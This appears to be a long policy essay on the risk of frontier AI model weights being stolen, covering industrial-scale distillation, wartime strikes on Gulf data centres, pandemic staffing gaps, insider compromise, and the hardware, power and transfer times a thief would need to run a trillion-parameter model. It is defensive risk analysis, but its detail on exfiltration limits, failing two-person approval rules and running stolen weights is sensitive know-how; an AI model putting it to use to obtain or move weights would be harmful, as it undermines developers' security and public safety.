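Open models stay close to closed ones partly because outsiders can copy a model's abilities without taking its weights. Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student's developer sends the teacher many questions and adjusts the student's weights until it gives similar answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes this as a cheap way to pass skills from a large model to a smaller one. Companies routinely do it with their own models. An outsider needs only a customer's access, so guards and encrypted disks don't prevent it.

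On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Their advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, says that since at least late 2024 the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, from American models. It says they got around bans on Chinese customers by buying access through grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations".

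SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek prompted models to write out their reasoning step by step, which teaches a student model the method as well as the answer. It also reports that MiniMax switched its questions to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, and that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and Lambert dates Kimi K3 to July, so Moonshot did this in less than two months.

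The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development. Heavy use of distillation does not show how much weaker the Chinese models would be without it, and parts of the advisory are imprecise. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and both DeepSeek models were out by January of that year. The agencies may have meant later updates. SecureWorld also points out that the agencies infer the Chinese government's awareness without offering direct evidence.

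A distilled model is an imperfect copy. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a memo that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum warns that the copy may also lack the original's safety measures. A militia could not run a distillation campaign itself, since that takes skilled staff and training hardware, but it can download the model once a company like Moonshot publishes the weights.

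### Abilities that developers hold back

A closed model can have a particular ability that no open model has, even if open models are only a few months behind on average. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a leap in its hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could secure their software. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI's estimate that open models lag by four to seven months compares them with closed models from before this jump, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same leap.

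In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI judged from public evidence that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. Someone who stole the model in April 2026 would have had a hacking tool that was not available for download and that very few people could buy.

Its general ability did not stay exclusive for long. In June Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on public sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. By November Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5's overall score. But Mozilla notes that Artificial Analysis scored Fable 5 as customers receive it, including the switch to the weaker model. A thief who took only the weights could run Fable 5 without that switch, and might have a more capable model than the published scores suggest,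 especially in the fields Anthropic considered dangerous.

Moonshot also reduced its open model's capacity for cyberattacks amid growing fears of AI-powered hacking, according to Baptista (2026) in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It removed cyberattack material from the training data before releasing the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent.

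Most of the ability therefore remained. Moonshot reported a score of 90.5 percent, so it presumably had a version that achieved it. A thief who found that version would have a model that failed the test half as often as the free one. That would be a real gain, but a much smaller one than everyone got when Moonshot replaced its previous model.

### What a thief gains in hacking and in biology

An open model is already good enough for many attacks. AISI ran models through a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, got as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result is weak evidence about well-protected targets. At advertised prices, a full-length run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model.

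Safeguards were only a minor obstacle. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and AISI then asked again. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop working attacks.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Developers had published the fixes, which show where the flaws are, but had not yet shipped them to users. In a failing state, where many organisations stop installing updates, attackers would have far more time to use such flaws. A group there that wants to attack its neighbours would gain little from a stolen frontier model.

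The extra ability would matter more against a bank or a military network abroad that keeps its software current. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. A theft would also give defenders less time. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix their systems before attackers have anything as good. If a thief had the weights on the first day, defenders would lose that period entirely. Project Glasswing tried to use the period. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, though they call efforts like Glasswing insufficient on their own.

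The evidence on biology is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. This suggests that GLM-5.2 is more willing to answer, but its answers may be wrong. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The general lag of three or four months is probably the best available guide to the difference in biological knowledge.

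A few extra months of knowledge should also help a biological attacker less than a hacker, whose work happens on a computer. The biological attacker still has to obtain materials, use specialised equipment and master hands-on skill, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found is very hard to pass on. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on these obstacles when they argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work when the attacker has AI. Their argument weakens if better models can stand in for an experienced colleague, for instance by working out why an experiment failed. In that case, a thief with a clearly better model might succeed in an attack that someone with a free model would abandon.

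### How long a stolen model stays ahead

Suppose open models trail closed ones by *L* months, and that a closed model as good as the stolen one goes on public sale *a* months after the theft. If one is already on sale, *a* is zero or negative. Open models then catch up with the stolen model *L* + *a* months after the theft. If the thief needs *d* months to get it running, the useful lead is

*L* + *a* − *d*

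If open models trail by four months and setup takes one month, a thief who takes a model on the day it goes on sale is ahead for three months. Stealing a model that has been on sale for three months gives no lead, and stealing one six months before release gives a lead of nine months. Mythos Preview was about two months from release in April, because Fable 5 went on sale in June. If open models trail by six or seven months in hacking, someone who stole Mythos Preview in April would have been ahead for eight or nine months, minus the setup time, and longer if open models were slow to repeat its jump in ability.

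Even a short lead over open models can let a thief do lasting harm. An attacker may need only a few weeks to break into a power company, and deaths in an epidemic can't be undone when open models catch up. The timing argument is more reassuring about thieves who want a model for everyday work, since they could soon have downloaded one just as good.

It also assumes that open models keep improving. If a crisis slows their progress to a fraction *k* of its normal speed, the catching-up takes longer and the lead becomes

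(*L* + *a*)/*k* − *d*

At half speed, the three-month lead in the first example becomes seven months, and at a quarter of normal speed it becomes 15 months. As *k* approaches zero, the lead grows without limit.

How much progress would slow depends on which countries collapse. If only the United States collapsed, Chinese companies could keep releasing models, but they would lose the American models they learn from. If the agencies are right about distillation, that would slow them considerably. If China collapsed, most open releases would stop. Ergo would still be available, but it was six months behind in December, compared with three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Companies might also keep training models but stop giving them away. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as depending more on economics than on ability, and a crisis could easily change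 the economics.

A catastrophe that halted training everywhere would preserve the thief's lead for as long as the hardware lasted, but would also keep it from growing. This is plausible because training a frontier model takes far more chips and people than running one, so some groups might still be able to use models after nobody could make new ones. On Mozilla's figures, the thief could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as those others could complete, or perhaps somewhat more with an unreleased model. Other groups would still have their downloaded copies of Kimi and GLM, and the original developer might still have its own weights, so the thief would not be the only one with a capable model.

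## How a war or pandemic could break security at data centres and AI companies

At the end of 2026, security specialists thought a capable government could probably steal model weights from OpenAI or Anthropic, even though both companies operated in places with working police, courts and power stations. A war or pandemic would add to the companies' existing weaknesses.

### Security before any crisis

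On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, RAND's level for stopping criminal syndicates and insiders. It attributed the rating to two people familiar with the reviews. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). The objection is reasonable, since an outsider can't easily check who holds which permissions or how fast staff respond to an alarm. But the rating fits Thiergart's estimate from the year before.

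Brianna Rosen, a former official of the US National Security Council who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that this was well below what they needed to defend against a country like China. Rosen wants them to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Mehta (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these measures could slow the development of new models. A company that puts them off for that reason would have to make them during a crisis, with fewer staff.

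*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on ai.rud.is, summarises a risk report that Anthropic published that month. Anthropic protects its model weights under a standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which it designed to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. The standard does not cover sophisticated insiders, or states that attack through a series of flaws unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can stop such attackers.

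The ASL-3 standard at first excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, according to the change log for Anthropic's safety policy (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2025, Anthropic extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone a state has compromised. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it protected under ASL-3. War makes it easier for a government to compromise an employee with money, appeals to patriotism, or threats against relatives who live within its reach.

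Anthropic also expects theft to become harder to prevent even in normal times. New computing capacity comes from suppliers whose security varies, and attackers' AI tools are improving faster than the defences. As companies make distillation harder, stealing the weights becomes more attractive. Anthropic lists ten controls, including limits on how much data can leave its systems, two-person approval for access to weights, and software that rejects sensitive commands from unapproved locations. The public version blacks out caveats on six of the ten without identifying which ones.

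Nobody had confirmed a theft of a frontier model's weights by December 2025, and none of the intrusions revealed in 2026 is known to have involved one. In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. In October the start-up Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, and Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that did not reach the weights. The same month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer later pleaded not guilty.

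Less advanced models have leaked. In January 2024 the French company Mistral acknowledged that an employee of one of its early customers had posted an unreleased model online. The employee did not need to break in, because Mistral had given the customer a copy. The frontier companies' clean record is some evidence that their models have not been stolen, but it is weaker evidence than a full count of warheads would be that none is missing.

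### The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The next afternoon, what Amazon first called "objects" struck one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Firefighters shut off the mains power and the backup generators, and Amazon had to wait for permission to turn the power back on, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*.

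Nearly 36 hours after it first reported a disruption, by The Stack's count, Amazon confirmed that drones had hit two of its buildings in the UAE and that another had landed close enough to a third, in Bahrain, to damage it. The strikes damaged the structures and cut the power, and water used to fight the fires ruined more equipment. About 60 Amazon services failed in the region, and an Abu Dhabi bank's mobile app stopped working.

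Amazon groups its cloud data centres into regions, each with at least three separate zones up to 100 kilometres apart, so that if one zone fails the others can take over its work. This design is meant for accidents. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, notes that the guards, fences and cameras at these sites are meant to keep out intruders and cannot stop missiles. Much of the vital equipment also stands outdoors. The analyst Sam Winter-Levy told the Financial Times that an attacker can shut down a data centre by destroying enough of its cooling units, without touching a server.

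On the first day Amazon expected to restore connections within hours, but the next day it said it would need at least a day. In April damage to a second zone took the whole Bahrain region offline. In July Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, but Amazon had moved its operations elsewhere in early April, according to *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* (Morales, 2026).

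On 15 September, six and a half months after the first strikes, Amazon gave up on restoring data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones (Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*). It was still working on the other two UAE zones. Most customers had already moved, using backups or whatever they could still copy. Amazon told customers to move their data to other parts of the world (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027 but set no date for reopening.

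Neither Amazon's statements nor the press accounts mention anyone stealing equipment or gaining unauthorised access to it. However, they cover the damage and lost service, not who entered the buildings or where the damaged disks went. It is also not publicly known whether any of the servers held a frontier model.

Iran seems to have wanted to do damage rather than steal. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Iran's Fars news agency claimed that the Bahrain strike was meant to identify the role such centres played in enemy intelligence work. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) adds that the US military ran Claude on Amazon's cloud for some intelligence tasks, though nobody has said whether the strikes affected those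 tasks.

The UAE and Bahrain both kept functioning governments. Their fire brigades arrived within hours, and their police could close the surrounding roads. The strikes are therefore good evidence of what war does to the machines, but much weaker evidence of who ends up with them when no police come to secure the site.

### How fighting opens a building

A fire brings strangers into rooms that few people are normally allowed to enter. Firefighters have to get in quickly, and people may die if a guard stops them to check their papers. Electricians, builders and salvage crews then come and go for months. Someone also has to collect, count and destroy thousands of damaged disks, possibly while the inventory system is down.

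Damage can also protect a secret, since a site without power holds only the copies on disk, which the owner has probably encrypted. The customer data that Amazon failed to restore may still be recoverable, because a spy may be willing to spend months of laboratory work on one disk, while a cloud company is trying to resume a service. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, engineers recovered about 99 percent of the data on a hard drive found in the wreckage. Encryption would have stopped them. A power cut also weakens physical security, because cameras, alarms and electronic locks stop working when their batteries run out.

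An occupying army can seize a site without destroying its equipment. Russia captured the closed nuclear plant at Chernobyl on the first day of its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The plant's security rules had assumed that the guards could call for help, but the nearest help was on the other side of the front. The staff on duty that day worked for more than three weeks before anyone could relieve them. Russian troops left at the end of March, and Ukrainian officials said they had taken hundreds of computers with them.

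Russia captured the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March 2022 and still holds it, but it needed the Ukrainian staff, who went on running the reactors under armed guard. Russia's state nuclear company pressed them to sign contracts with it, and from February 2024 the occupiers barred those who had refused from the plant. Employees in that position may sign without supporting the occupier. An AI engineer in an occupied town could face the same choice, and their password would still work until someone at headquarters cancelled it.

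Other people change sides more willingly. On 2 March 2014, as Russia was taking over Crimea, the head of Ukraine's navy swore loyalty to the Russian-backed authorities there, one day after Ukraine appointed him. Most of the Ukrainian troops on the peninsula stayed when Russia annexed it. The bomber officers at Uzin also chose between two governments in 1992, and in both cases the men kept their access while their loyalty changed. Companies can't vet staff for which side they would take in a conflict that hasn't yet forced them to choose. Requiring a second person's approval to export the weights helps, unless a whole team changes sides together.

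War also wears down the defenders who stay loyal. In December 2023 Russian hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and cut off some 24 million customers. The cyber chief of Ukraine's security service said they had been in the network since at least May, which means they went unnoticed for about seven months even though Kyivstar had good reason to expect an attack. The hackers exposed themselves by destroying systems, but spies who only wanted to copy a file could have left undetected.

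For American developers, these dangers apply mainly to copies of model weights held abroad, because a foreign army seems much less likely to occupy California than a place where a cloud company rents out chips. A civil war in the United States would expose the headquarters, the staff and most of the hardware at once. The Ukrainian cases are less useful for judging that risk, because the occupier would be another part of the same country and would have supporters inside the company.

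### Ukraine's evacuation of state data

The obvious way to protect data from an advancing army is to move it before the army arrives. Ukrainian law kept government data off foreign clouds until parliament changed it on 17 February 2022, a week before the Russian invasion. On the day the invasion began, Ukrainian and Amazon officials met in London and listed the records to save first, including the population, property and tax registers. Amazon sent suitcase-sized storage devices into Ukraine through Poland, and officials filled them and sent them back. Microsoft, which moved other systems to its cloud, later wrote that an early Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a government data centre.

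Amazon said it had rescued about 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes) of data. Nobody has reported the loss of a device. A thief would probably have gained little from one, because the devices encrypt their data and the keys travel separately.

Ukraine's success is encouraging for AI companies, which would have much less data to move, since ten petabytes would hold thousands of frontier models. A company can delete a threatened copy of a model that it also holds elsewhere, so evacuation makes sense mainly for things that exist in one or two places, such as an unreleased model, a half-finished training run or the keys themselves. These include the weights a thief would most want.

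Moving model weights in a hurry would mean switching off some of the protections. Suppose a company lets no more than 50 gigabytes a day leave its most sensitive systems. Sending out a two-terabyte model would take 40 days, for the company as well as for a thief. To finish in an afternoon, someone would have to lift the limit, approve a new storage location and accept commands from an unfamiliar place, all of which Anthropic's controls are meant to prevent. This would make theft easier for an insider, because a large transfer to a new address would look like part of the planned move.

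Ukraine changed its law to let government data be stored abroad only a week before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, but its officials knew which registers mattered and the state kept giving orders. The copies abroad were safer from missiles, but hackers still took many of the Justice Ministry's registers offline for weeks in December 2024.

Under a 2017 agreement, Estonia keeps backup copies of important registers in Luxembourg, in rooms with legal protection similar to an embassy's. A company that sends its model weights abroad has no such protection, so the host government could order it to hand them over.

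### What COVID-19 did to guarded sites

Most guarded sites kept working during COVID-19, even though it hit almost every country at once. In March 2020 the US government listed data centre engineers and security staff as essential workers so that lockdowns would not keep them at home. In a survey that spring by the Uptime Institute, an industry body, only a few percent of operators reported an outage that they blamed on the pandemic. Equinix, a large data centre company, closed its buildings in France, Germany, Italy and Spain to customers and visitors, which improved security in that fewer outsiders came in.

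Nuclear sites also coped. By June 2020 no country had told the IAEA that the pandemic's effect on staff or supplies had forced it to shut a power reactor. At Sellafield, Britain's main nuclear waste site, about 8 percent of the workforce was at home by mid-March, and managers closed a reprocessing plant in an orderly way while they still had enough staff to do it.

The COVID-19 pandemic disrupted security checks at nuclear sites more than it disrupted guarding. Guards stayed at their posts, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspended the mock attacks it uses to test them at power plants and let operators postpone some of their training. The IAEA kept its inspectors travelling, but had to charter aircraft for the first time in its history. A bankrupt government or a collapsed airline industry would have ended those trips.

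A short gap in inspections does little damage by itself, but it lets other failures continue. Failures can go unnoticed for months even when a company is operating normally. From May 2025 to April 2026, a faulty setting at Anthropic left the filter for dangerous biological questions switched off for the outside workers who rate its models' answers. ai.rud.is reports that around 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with the models in that time. Nobody noticed the fault because the same setting had disabled the log that would have recorded the filter's warnings. Anthropic later searched the messages it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

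AI companies use a lot of monitoring software, which can cover some of the work of staff who are ill. Anthropic's automated monitors scan part of the traffic on its internal systems and flag about 50 cases a week for researchers to review by hand. In an epidemic, the monitors would presumably keep flagging cases as long as they had power, even if no researchers were available to review them.

### Remote work and the vaccine spies

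In 2020, companies hurriedly set up remote connections so that engineers could work from home. That April, the American and British cyber security agencies warned that criminals and state-backed hackers were looking for flaws in these connections. If a company has strict rules about where its staff may work, keeping them during a lockdown leaves fewer people able to repair its systems, while relaxing them makes its security depend partly on engineers' homes, which may have flatmates and old routers.

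Spies and other hackers also targeted work on covid-19 vaccines. In July 2020 Britain, Canada and the United States accused a group tied to Russian intelligence of trying to steal vaccine research from organisations in all three countries. Five days later American prosecutors announced charges against two Chinese hackers who, among other things, had looked for weaknesses in the networks of companies working on vaccines and treatments. In December the European Medicines Agency, which was assessing the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine, disclosed a cyberattack, and some of the stolen documents appeared online the following month.

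The pandemic clearly made the laboratories' secrets more valuable, but these cases do not show that it weakened their defences. Governments that had shown little interest in a vaccine company in 2019 badly wanted its data a year later. An AI model that was good at designing vaccines or treatments would attract the same attention in the next pandemic, even if its owner's security were no worse than before.

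A disease severe enough to empty an AI company's security team would probably do the same to many of the spy agencies trying to steal from it, since they also depend on offices, salaries and electricity. The most likely thieves would then be the company's own unpaid employees.

Airport security screeners worked without pay during the American government shutdown of 2018–19. After about a month, roughly 10 percent failed to turn up on the worst day, around three times the rate a year earlier. The screeners knew they would eventually get their back pay, but many data centre guards work for contractors and would have no such assurance if the contractor went bankrupt. COVID-19 provides almost no evidence of how unpaid staff behave, because rich governments borrowed heavily to keep people in their jobs.

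### How far the evidence reaches

COVID-19 killed fewer than one in a hundred of the people it infected, and most of those who died were old, so a healthy 35-year-old guard had good reason to keep going to work. Guards would have less reason to do so if a disease killed a tenth or a third of working-age adults, and data centres' experience in 2020 doesn't show how their staff would respond.

The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014 is a small-scale example of what a deadlier epidemic could do. It killed around 8 percent of Liberia's doctors, nurses and midwives. In August that year a crowd broke into an isolation centre in Monrovia, the capital, and carried off mattresses that patients had been lying on, and patients fled. Some of the crowd reportedly did not believe the disease was real. Fear of infection is more likely to keep guards away than looters, because the guards know about the danger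 inside.

Absence also does its harm unevenly, as a rule requiring two people to approve each access to the weights illustrates. Suppose six people can give that approval, and each is absent with probability *q*, independently of the others. Fewer than two will be at work with probability

*q*⁶ + 6*q*⁵(1 − *q*)

| Share of staff absent | Chance that fewer than two of the six are at work |
|---|---|
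| 10% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 0.2% |
| 40% | 4% |
| 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 66% |

At the levels of absence Sellafield reported, the rule would almost never fail. Failures start to matter when about 40 percent of staff are absent, and at 60 percent the rule fails nearly one day in four. Real absences would cluster because colleagues infect one another, so failures would start to matter at lower levels of absence. A system that had no difficulty during COVID-19 could therefore still fail in a crisis three or four times as disruptive.

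When two approvers aren't available, a company can refuse all access, which keeps the weights safe but may leave a broken service unrepaired. Or it can let one person act alone, which gives a single unpaid engineer access that was supposed to require two people. I expect most managers would choose the second option after a few weeks of angry customers.

### War and disease compared

War tends to raise the danger sharply at a few sites, while disease raises it a little everywhere. The total risk can come out the same. Take 50 sites again, with invented figures. In a regional war, three sites near the fighting each have a 20 percent chance of leaking and the other 47 have 0.1 percent. In an epidemic, every site has 1.4 percent. If sites leak independently, the chance of at least one leak is

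War: 1 − 0.8³ × 0.999⁴⁷ ≈ 51%

Epidemic: 1 − 0.986⁵⁰ ≈ 51%

The war and the epidemic differ much more in their remedies than in their total risk. In the war, a company can cut the risk to about 5 percent by removing its model from the three threatened sites in time, but removing it from three sites in the epidemic only cuts the risk to 48 percent. To reach 5 percent in the epidemic, the company would have to keep the model at only three or four sites and stop serving most of its customers.

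A pandemic gives more warning than a war. COVID-19 took about two months to get from the first reports in Wuhan to lockdowns in Europe, and Sellafield used the time to close its plant properly. In the UAE, the first drones hit Amazon facilities a day after the war began. But a gradual loss of staff is easier to ignore than an attack. A security team can shrink by two people a week without anyone ever declaring an emergency.

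A war and a pandemic can also happen at the same time. Armies spread disease, and a government weakened by an epidemic is a tempting target. A company that had planned to withdraw to a distant site might then find no healthy staff there.

### What would settle the question

Much of the disagreement about whether security would fail comes from missing information that the companies could supply. No frontier developer appears to have published a plan for losing half its security staff or for a war reaching one of its cloud sites. A useful plan would state how many staff would have to be absent before the company closed a site, who may lift the limits on outgoing data, and what happens if too few people are left to give the required approvals. A company could publish such a plan without revealing anything that would help a thief.

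Exercises would be better evidence than plans. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally sends mock attackers against each American nuclear power plant at least once every three years and publishes a summary of the results. Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to hire outside testers to simulate attacks, including theft by insiders, and to test its physical security. Such tests would be harder if they were run in a week when 40 percent of the security team had orders to stay at home, or during a practice evacuation.

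Amazon already has evidence from a real attack. It could disclose who entered the damaged buildings in the Gulf, how long the cameras and locks went without power, and whether it has accounted for every disk.

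## What it takes to run a stolen model

A disk missing from a data centre is dangerous only if someone can read it and has machines that can run the model it holds. If an armed group enters a data centre that was serving a closed model, what the group gains depends first on whether the power is still on.

### Disks without keys

If the power is off, the weights on the group's disks are probably encrypted. A modern cipher typically uses a 256-bit key, one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers. A computer that tried a billion billion keys every second would need around 10⁵¹ years on average to find the right one. Without the key, the disks are useless unless someone finds a flaw in the cipher.

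*Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), a paper on models on small devices, assumes that an attacker can easily get the encrypted model but not the key. It adds that encryption doesn't protect the stored file from sabotage. Someone who seizes the file can therefore destroy the weights even without the key.

Some encryption keys never leave the machine. *SSD instance store volumes for EC2 instances*, a manual page from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes local drives that encrypt all their data with a key made by the hardware. When a customer stops the rented machine, the hardware destroys the key and nobody can recover it. Even Amazon's staff can't reach the module that holds the key, according to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*.

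Amazon's manual describes only deliberate shutdowns, but a blackout also erases any key that exists only in ordinary memory. Memory chips store each bit as a tiny electric charge that leaks away soon after the power fails. A company that expects to restart its service after a power cut must therefore keep another copy of the key or the weights somewhere else, and the captor has to find that copy.

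If the power is on, the captor is much better placed, because the chips hold the weights unencrypted. Methods for calculating with encrypted numbers exist, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, explains that they are still too slow for large models. The paper recommends confidential computing, in which a key service can release the decryption key only after the hardware has proved that it is running the approved program. A captor who installs a different program gets no key. The paper covers only models in use, and warns that an insecure backup of the weights can defeat this protection.

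Companies are still building such systems. Gekker and colleagues report that OpenAI is working on them with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. They also describe a proposed sealed device that would store the weights and do all the calculations internally. A forum post, *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, gives about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch services of this kind by mid-2027.

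### Why the staff may matter more than the building

A group that seizes encrypted disks without the decryption key might never recover the model weights from the disks alone, so it needs someone whose login still works. An engineer with permission to copy the weights could do so in hours, willingly or at gunpoint.

Most people at a rented data centre are guards and technicians who work for the cloud company. They can replace a failed disk but can't decrypt the developer's files. The people who can decrypt them may be in another country, in which case threatening the technicians would achieve little directly, although a captor could hold them hostage and demand the keys from headquarters.

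Headquarters can also cancel an engineer's login as soon as it learns of the seizure, but this doesn't erase weights that a running machine has already decrypted. Depending on the design, the machine may not need the key again until it restarts. Captors who let the generator run out of fuel could therefore lose access to the model, and would need the owner's help to get it back, much as the RSF needed Zain's technicians in Khartoum.

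In the first hours, the company therefore wants the machines off, while the captor wants them running until it finds someone who can log in. A power cut helps the company in this respect, although it can also disable cameras and door locks.

### Coded locks on warheads

A country can also have nuclear warheads but be unable to use them because of their coded locks, as Ukraine found in 1992. The newest American type takes a 12-digit code and disables the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Designers built later locks so that tampering ruins the weapon's working parts, and the weapon then has to go back to the factory.

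A warhead lock has to limit the number of attempts because a 12-digit code has only a trillion combinations, which a fast computer could try in moments. A thief can make unlimited attempts on a stolen encrypted file, and can attack a thousand copies at once, but this doesn't help when there are 10⁷⁷ possible keys.

Encryption also protects better than a warhead's lock against someone with plenty of time. A locked warhead still contains plutonium or enriched uranium, and by the Russian estimate Ukraine needed only months to take control of its missiles. Nothing valuable can be extracted from a file that stays encrypted. But a warhead has the advantage of staying locked until someone orders its use, while a commercial model is unlocked all day.

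The locks on nuclear missiles and on AI models both depend on people keeping a code secret. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that the Air Force set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way until 1977, because commanders feared that crews wouldn't have the real codes in a war. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used a code of eight zeros to enable a missile, which doesn't quite contradict him. An AI company faces a similar temptation, since a key that is hard to reach makes it hard to restore the service after a failure. After a long outage, an engineer may decide to keep a spare copy of the key near the machines.

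### A model with a trillion parameters

If the group does get readable weights, any estimate of what it needs to run the model has to start from an assumed size, because developers of closed models don't publish that figure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that the largest models had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released that year, has about a trillion. The estimate here uses one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each.

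The file is 1 terabyte and fits on one portable drive. Sending it over a line that carries 1 gigabit per second takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours

This assumes that nothing limits outgoing traffic. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found that compression can make weights easier to smuggle out.

To run at full speed, the model has to fit in the chips' memory. The H200, a chip made by the leading AI chipmaker, NVIDIA, has 141 gigabytes. Seven of these chips hold 987 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. Eight hold 1,128, which leaves 128 gigabytes for working memory, where the model stores data about the text it is processing. NVIDIA's DGX H200 server has exactly eight H200s and draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts.

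A diesel generator produces about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity from a litre of fuel. Running the server at full power all day therefore takes

10.2 kW × 24 hours ÷ 3.5 kWh per litre ≈ 70 litres

That is about 25,500 litres a year, less than one large road tanker carries. All the electricity becomes heat, roughly as much as five household fan heaters give off. An air conditioner that removes three units of heat per unit of electricity would use another 23 litres a day.

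A model with five trillion parameters would be larger than the range Pattern Labs and Anthropic gave for 2025. It would need 36 of the same chips, or five servers. The physical weights of the servers below are NVIDIA's figures for the H100 version, an earlier eight-chip server with the same power limit.

| | 1 trillion parameters | 5 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| File size | 1 TB | 5 TB |
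| Transfer at 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 11 hours |
| Servers with eight H200 chips | 1 | 5 |
| Weight of servers | 130 kg | 650 kg |
| Maximum power | 10.2 kW | 51 kW |
| Diesel per day, before cooling | 70 litres | 350 litres |

The larger model also needs fast network links between the servers and someone who can configure them. A gang could run the smaller model with a van and a rented workshop. A militia that already fuels trucks and armoured vehicles could easily run either.

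Speed isn't much of an obstacle either. Each H200 reads its memory at up to 4.8 terabytes per second, so eight together can read a 1-terabyte model about 38 times a second. If the model uses all its weights for each token, it can write at most about 38 tokens a second for one user, several times faster than people read. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token and can go faster.

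The hardware can be outside the failed state. Someone who gets the file out can send it to a partner in a country with reliable electricity, and the partner can buy a server or rent one under a false name. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, renting eight chips costs $576 a day. The power cuts and fuel shortages of a collapse therefore hinder a group that has to run the model locally much more than one with partners abroad.

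### Hardware that looters could move

An eight-chip server is awkward but not especially difficult to steal. The H100 version weighs 130 kilograms and is 36 centimetres high, so four people or a pallet truck can move it. Fans cool it, and it runs on the 200 to 240 volt mains supply used in most countries, but it draws 10 kilowatts, which requires heavier wiring than an ordinary socket has.

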